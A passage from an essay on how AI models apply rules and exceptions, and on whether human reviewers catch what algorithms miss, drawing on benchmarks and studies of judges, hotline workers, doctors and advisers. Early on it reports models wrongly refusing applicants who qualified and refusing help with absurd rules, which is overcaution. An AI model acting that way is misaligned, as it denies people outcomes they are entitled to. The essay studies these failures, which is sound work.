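GPT-4o was similarly strict about contracts. *AI and the Law*, an overview of Katz's research, reports that people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other party faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct.

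### Exceptions that somebody wrote down

Several tests from 2026 concern a different ability, applying exceptions that are already in the rules. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund policy. Customers can return items within seven days, but they can return opened items only if they are defective. The model has to recognize that an item is defective and apply the rules in the right order, but it doesn't have to decide whether defects should matter, because whoever wrote the policy already decided that.

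Language models that read the whole case can still misapply exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* tests models on rules in which one exception overrides another, including an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 spacecraft questions correctly. The researchers asked the other seven questions ten more times each, and the model got all 70 answers wrong. In each of those seven cases, it refused someone who qualified.

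A more detailed prompt reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An agency relying on tests from March would have had outdated results within weeks. On a harder set of 20 insurance cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly at one of its settings. The researchers work for a company that makes a competing rule engine, so they had an interest in finding failures, but they also reported the improvements.

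Other tests differ on how common such errors are and on which kind is more frequent:

- In August 2026, Yu and colleagues reported results for 11 models on questions that each combined five rules, with exceptions, conflicts and priorities among them. The best model earned about half the available points. Graders also gave points for the reasoning, so this does not mean that half its final answers were wrong.
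- *SafePyramid* (2026), published in June, tests whether models can judge conversations against a written policy. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not apply.
- *ContextAdapt* (2026), published in September, tests exceptions to professional rules. Models missed an exception that applied in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly invoked one in 1.3%.

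The low error rates in *ContextAdapt* suggest that models can usually apply a simple documented exception. If the hospital benefit's rules included "distance means distance travelled when a road is closed", a model would probably handle the pensioner's claim well, provided the file mentioned the road. However, the closed road would then be a foreseen feature, because someone had already written a rule for it.

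### Exceptions that nobody wrote

*Blind Refusal* (April 2026) comes closer to the pensioner's problem. It tests what models do when users ask for help getting around rules that are unjust or absurd, or that should perhaps have an exception for the user's circumstances. It reports that models refuse to help. It scores whether a response would let the user get around the rule separately from whether the model considers that the rule might not deserve to be followed in this case.

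A model used for decision support needs only to point out a possible reason for an exception. It can recommend refusal under the written conditions and still tell the official that the claimant's route is closed and that this might matter. The official, who may have a legal duty to consider exceptions, can then decide. A model that refuses to help someone evade a rule might be more willing to suggest an exception to an official who can grant it, so the refusals in *Blind Refusal* do not show how a model would behave in a benefits office.

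An agency could test this with three copies of an ordinary claim. It would leave the first unchanged, add a sentence to the second about taking a ferry because the road is closed, and add one to the third about the husband's career as a trapeze artist. It would then instruct the model, without mentioning roads, to list any fact that might affect the claim but that the conditions do not cover. A useful model would list the ferry trip but not the husband's career.

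Repeating the test with many invented facts would show how often the model reports relevant facts that its instructions do not name, and how often it sends officials irrelevant ones. The agency would have to think of the facts for the test, but it would not give the model a list of them.

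## Whether human reviewers notice what the classifier missed

A note that a claimant now comes by ferry affects the decision only if an official reads it and acts on it. Supporters of human review expect officials to do this, while psychologists who have compared people's judgments with formulas expect officials mostly to add mistakes. Researchers have since examined overrides in bail courts and at a child-protection hotline, and looked for signs that doctors and student advisers use facts their software lacks.

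### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk score. The software recommends releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judge decides. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest).

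Comparing raw misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more of the risky defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 commit misconduct. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated least risky would have done so, the judge's choices led to two more cases of misconduct for the same number of releases.

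The number 12 is hard to find because the judge may have detained some of the 80 people with the lowest scores, and nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done outside. But cases reached the judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar group of defendants. The researchers looked at how misconduct among low-scoring defendants varied with the share each judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

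On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random, which was the pessimistic assumption in the made-up example of 1,000 cases.

The results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes taken separately. Recht's objection that a score leaves out other things judges care about, such as a defendant's children, is weaker here than usual, because the law requires these judges to consider only misconduct.

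### What set the better judges apart

The better judges were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, but their backgrounds were otherwise similar, including their demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar records, so they probably did better because of how they used information that the algorithm did not have.

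To check this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded factors. The better judges outperformed this model of their decisions, which suggests that the unrecorded facts they used were relevant. The other judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians had.

The weaker judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little on aggravating factors that predict a lot. They set money bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to order counseling or treatment for addiction. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been accused of a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates.

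In a survey, the judges ranked the factors that mattered to them in setting money bail. The weaker and better judges gave similar answers about recorded factors. Among unrecorded factors, the weaker judges placed far more importance on demographic ones such as race, while the better judges placed far more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

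Angelova and colleagues average all of a judge's overrides together. An override based on jail records showing that the defendant was in custody on his last court date counts the same as one based on a bad feeling. The study therefore does not answer Grove and Meehl's question of whether overrides based on a specific, checkable fact are usually right. But it does show that some people with information the formula doesn't use can beat it, and that a court could not have identified them by their years of experience.

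### When the score itself is wrong

The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that shows the workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to later place the child outside the home, or how likely someone is to call about the child again. If the placement part of the score reaches 18, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

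The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had shown workers incorrect scores, though most were close to the right ones. Using data on 11,802 calls, the researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
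| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | About 30% |

The workers were thus less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. In cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. The outcomes also supported their decisions to investigate. Among the families they investigated after seeing a score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

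The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They still investigated most of the families mistakenly labelled "mandatory", though some of these families may well have needed investigating.

The glitch is only partly a test of whether reviewers notice unrecorded features, because it affected facts that the county had on record. If a query returned zero for a family's earlier contacts with child welfare, the worker could open the data system and find them. Similarly, if the program read a distance of 30 miles as 0, a benefits official could find the mistake by checking the claim form, but no form records that the road was closed.

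The workers also heard the calls, which may have included facts that weren't in any database. The study can't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of the records. Its main comparison also uses the correctly calculated score as the standard, so if a caller described something alarming and the worker rightly overrode a correctly calculated low score, that would count as a departure from the standard.

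De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. The workers had made these decisions without a score before 2016, so they knew how to read the raw records, and they had time to do so. The software showed them only a number, with no summary of the family's history that might have discouraged them from checking the records. It is uncertain whether staff who joined after the software arrived would do as well.

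### Swapping decisions between identical cases

Errors in weighing ordinary facts can hide the benefit of extra knowledge, as Grove and Meehl acknowledged, so *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tests for the knowledge directly. The test takes pairs of cases with the same recorded factors, x, and swaps the two human decisions. If the person used only x, the swap should remove errors as often as it adds them. If it usually adds errors, the person was responding to something outside x.

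Suppose that the two claims in each of these pairs have the same twelve values:

| Pair | Right answers | Official's decisions | Errors | Errors after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay, refuse | Pay, refuse | 0 | 2 |
| B | Pay, refuse | Refuse, pay | 2 | 0 |
| C | Pay, refuse | Pay, pay | 1 | 1 |
| D | Pay, pay | Pay, refuse | 1 | 1 |

Only pairs like A and B provide evidence, because the swap makes no difference in the others. An official who knew nothing beyond the twelve values would produce pairs like A and pairs like B equally often. If an official's decisions included five pairs like A and none like B, the chance of this happening by luck would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. It is more likely that the official had found out about the road.

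Statisticians write the hypothesis under test as:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | x

Here Y is the right answer and Ŷ is the person's decision. The formula means that, among cases with the same description, the decision is unrelated to the right answer.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. For this decision, hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. The researchers counted admission as the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but returned within 30 days.

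The doctors did badly if judged by accuracy alone. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed it, and so were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time, and would have admitted 97% of the patients who needed it, nearly as many as the doctors' 99%.

The swap test nevertheless showed that the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs, removed errors in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. An imbalance this large is extremely unlikely to be luck. No algorithm limited to the nine facts, however complicated, could have told the two patients in any pair apart.

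The doctors may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but are not part of the score. The test doesn't identify which extra fact they used, but a hospital that identified it could add it to the score. The result therefore shows a limit of the score's nine inputs, not of algorithms in general.

The test also needs the right answers and many pairs of nearly identical cases, which become scarce as the list of factors grows. A hospital learns the right answers from what happens to the patients, but a benefits agency would have to get them by carefully deciding the cases a second time.

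Reviewers' extra knowledge may still improve overall accuracy only slightly. A follow-up study, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), divided the same patients into seven groups that simple algorithms could not usefully divide further. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions for each group reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 test patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

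The doctors' judgment added more in some groups than in others, so the researchers also considered sending doctors only the group where it added the most and automating the other 86% of decisions. This would have reduced the admission rate among patients who did not need admission from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it would have caught only 97.4% of the patients who did need admission, and guidelines call for at least 99%.

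### Advisers who talk to students

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the swap test for people who act on cases instead of predicting outcomes. They used data from a randomized trial at Georgia State University with 1,037 students who entered in 2016. The 517 students in the control group had ordinary advisers, and the other 520 had specially trained advisers who used software alerts about struggling students. The program had five of these advisers over the course of the trial, and they held 5,269 meetings. After four years, students in the program had better grades and more credits on average than the control group, and after six years more of them had graduated.

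The advisers recorded what they did at each meeting, choosing from a list of 20 actions. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings to test. They paired students who looked alike in the university's data, swapped the advisers' actions, and checked whether this weakened the link between the actions and the students' later results. Five actions passed the test:

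- making a degree plan
- asking the student to book an appointment
- correcting the student's schedule
- warning about problems with progress toward the degree
- recommending a schedule.

These five types account for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data (67%), so the researchers estimate that context outside the data plausibly guided about two in three actions. The true share could be much lower, because the estimate counts every action of a type that passed the test, even if the adviser had no special reason for it in that student's case. The estimate could also miss some well-chosen actions of rare types, which the test has trouble detecting.

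Passing the test is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. The researchers define an action as showing expertise if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something missing from the data, and that same fact makes the action more helpful. Such an action will almost always be linked to results among students who look alike in the data, but the link can have other causes. For example, a student who asks for help with next term's schedule probably already plans to return, so recommending a schedule would be linked to staying enrolled even if the advice were useless.

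Three of the five actions were linked to worse results. Either the actions harmed students, or the advisers had correctly chosen them for students who were already in trouble. The researchers prove that data on recorded facts, actions and results can't establish expertise without further assumptions.

The researchers therefore also read the advisers' notes. One adviser chose classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another learned that a student was staying with friends and relatives because the family had no permanent home. A database of grades and test scores probably would not contain either fact. The notes are better evidence than the 67% figure that advisers pay attention to unrecorded features. However, the researchers did not have the software's past predictions, so they can't show that an adviser corrected a particular one.

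The advisers also worked in unusually good conditions. Each had about 150 students, half the university's usual number, and students in the program had about ten meetings each. Of the eleven institutions in the trial, only Georgia State had significant gains, which the trial's original researchers attribute partly to problems carrying out the program at the others. A benefits official who spends a minute on each file and never speaks to the claimant has far less chance to hear about a flood.

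### Reviewers who stop looking

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. An official makes an error of omission if he never opens the pensioner's letter because the software has not flagged her claim, and an error of commission if he reads about the ferry but pays anyway because the screen shows "yes" with high confidence. Earlier studies, many of airline pilots, found that people are more likely to make such errors under time pressure or on complicated tasks, and less likely when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

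Better software can make reviewers less likely to notice what it missed. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that they had to judge the applicants' math ability, which was not obvious from the résumés. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly, and did not improve with practice. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people have less reason to pay attention as the AI improves.

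*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar drop in effort in an online fact-checking experiment. People worked less hard when the AI's prediction was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The same person can therefore put too little effort into looking for new facts and still rely too much on the ones they already have.

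This is bad news for the flooded pensioner, whose claim gets a confident yes.

Even so, people do not always defer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two equally defensible models on slightly different past data to score applicants from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

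When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would have increased their chances by roughly a quarter. The result is good evidence against blind deference but can't exclude a modest influence.

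The experiment also can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them while allowing for their imprecision. It did not test whether the officers noticed facts that the models lacked, although they had recommendation letters that the models never received. The university presented the score as a rough signal, whereas an official whose screen shows "pay" is given a recommendation. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

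The policy scholar Ben Green reaches a harsher conclusion about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. Requiring it then creates a false sense of security about faulty tools and lets agencies blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green also says that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

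Green would require agencies to justify the tool and produce evidence that their form of review works before adopting either. This is sensible, and the hotline study shows that some forms of review might meet the requirement. But if an agency responded to Green's criticism by removing the reviewer, claimants would have nobody to tell about relevant facts that the tool's inputs leave out.

### Giving private information the wrong weight

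A reviewer who does learn an unrecorded fact still has to decide how far to depart from the output. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight w every time:

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

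Suppose w is one half and the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas. A shopkeeper knows about a festival that the algorithm has no data on, predicts 200, and settles on 150, which is too low if the festival estimate is sound. The next week the algorithm predicts 100 again. The shopkeeper has no special information but guesses 120 and settles on 110, when accepting the algorithm's prediction would have been better. A constant weight makes people follow the algorithm too closely when they know something useful and too loosely when they do not. In the experiment, this habit increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

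The equivalent in a benefits office would be an official who is slightly skeptical of every output. This official might override the output on a few ordinary claims for no good reason, yet only hesitate before refusing the pensioner, even though the closed road should settle the matter.

People can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines private information with an AI recommendation, and examines when the recommendation makes decisions worse. One mistake it considers is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent. The judge in the Loomis case may have made this mistake with the COMPAS scores.

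### Ways to organize the review

A simple improvement is to show reviewers which factors the software uses. In a second experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, this reduced prediction errors by 25%, even though people still could not see how the algorithm combined the factors. For the hospital benefit, this would mean giving officials the list of twelve factors. A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, which reduced errors by 34%.

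An agency could also ask officials to decide before they see the output. This keeps the output from influencing their first impression, and the agency can later check how often seeing the output changed their minds for the better. But an independent decision reflects both the official's private information and their inconsistencies. If a judge puts a defendant's risk at 35% and the tool puts it at 20%, the 15-point gap might come from a fact the judge heard in court or from a different reading of the same criminal record.

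*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, rather than asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, because they no longer have to reweigh facts the algorithm already uses. For the hospital benefit, the form might include the question, "What do you know about this claim that is not in the twelve boxes, and does it change the answer?"

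The hotline used a different safeguard, requiring a supervisor's approval to close cases with the "mandatory" label. Workers still overrode the label and closed about a third of those cases, and they did so more often when the label was wrong. But the county applied the rule to every such case, so nobody can tell whether approval improved the overrides or only slowed them down.

Written reasons for overrides let an agency find gaps in its list of factors. At Georgia State, the notes contained 166 reasons for asking a student to book an appointment, and 109 of them concerned low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment. A university could easily record missed appointments and include them in its alerts. Similarly, if "road closed" kept appearing as a reason for overrides, a benefits agency could record road closures and add them to its factors.

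Other reasons are harder to turn into factors. Advisers who corrected a schedule mentioned course loads, doubts about a particular class, credits from elsewhere and scholarship rules, often in combinations unique to one student. Schechtman and colleagues describe this as a long tail, and doubt that simply collecting more data would capture it. Adding the common reasons to the list would save advisers some work, but they would still need to talk to students about the rest.

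Reasons are more useful if the agency also tracks results. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the unrecorded facts that helped the best judges, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. Where teaching fails, they raise the possibility of limiting the least skilled judges' discretion. To do this fairly, a court would need many decisions from each judge and cases assigned more or less at random.

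A benefits agency could test its reviewers with invented claims, as it can test its software. It could slip a few into their ordinary work, some with a letter about a closed road and some with an irrelevant letter. No real claimant would lose money if a reviewer got one wrong. The agency could then count how many reviewers opened the letter, how many understood that the road closure mattered, and how many overrode the software's recommendation to pay.
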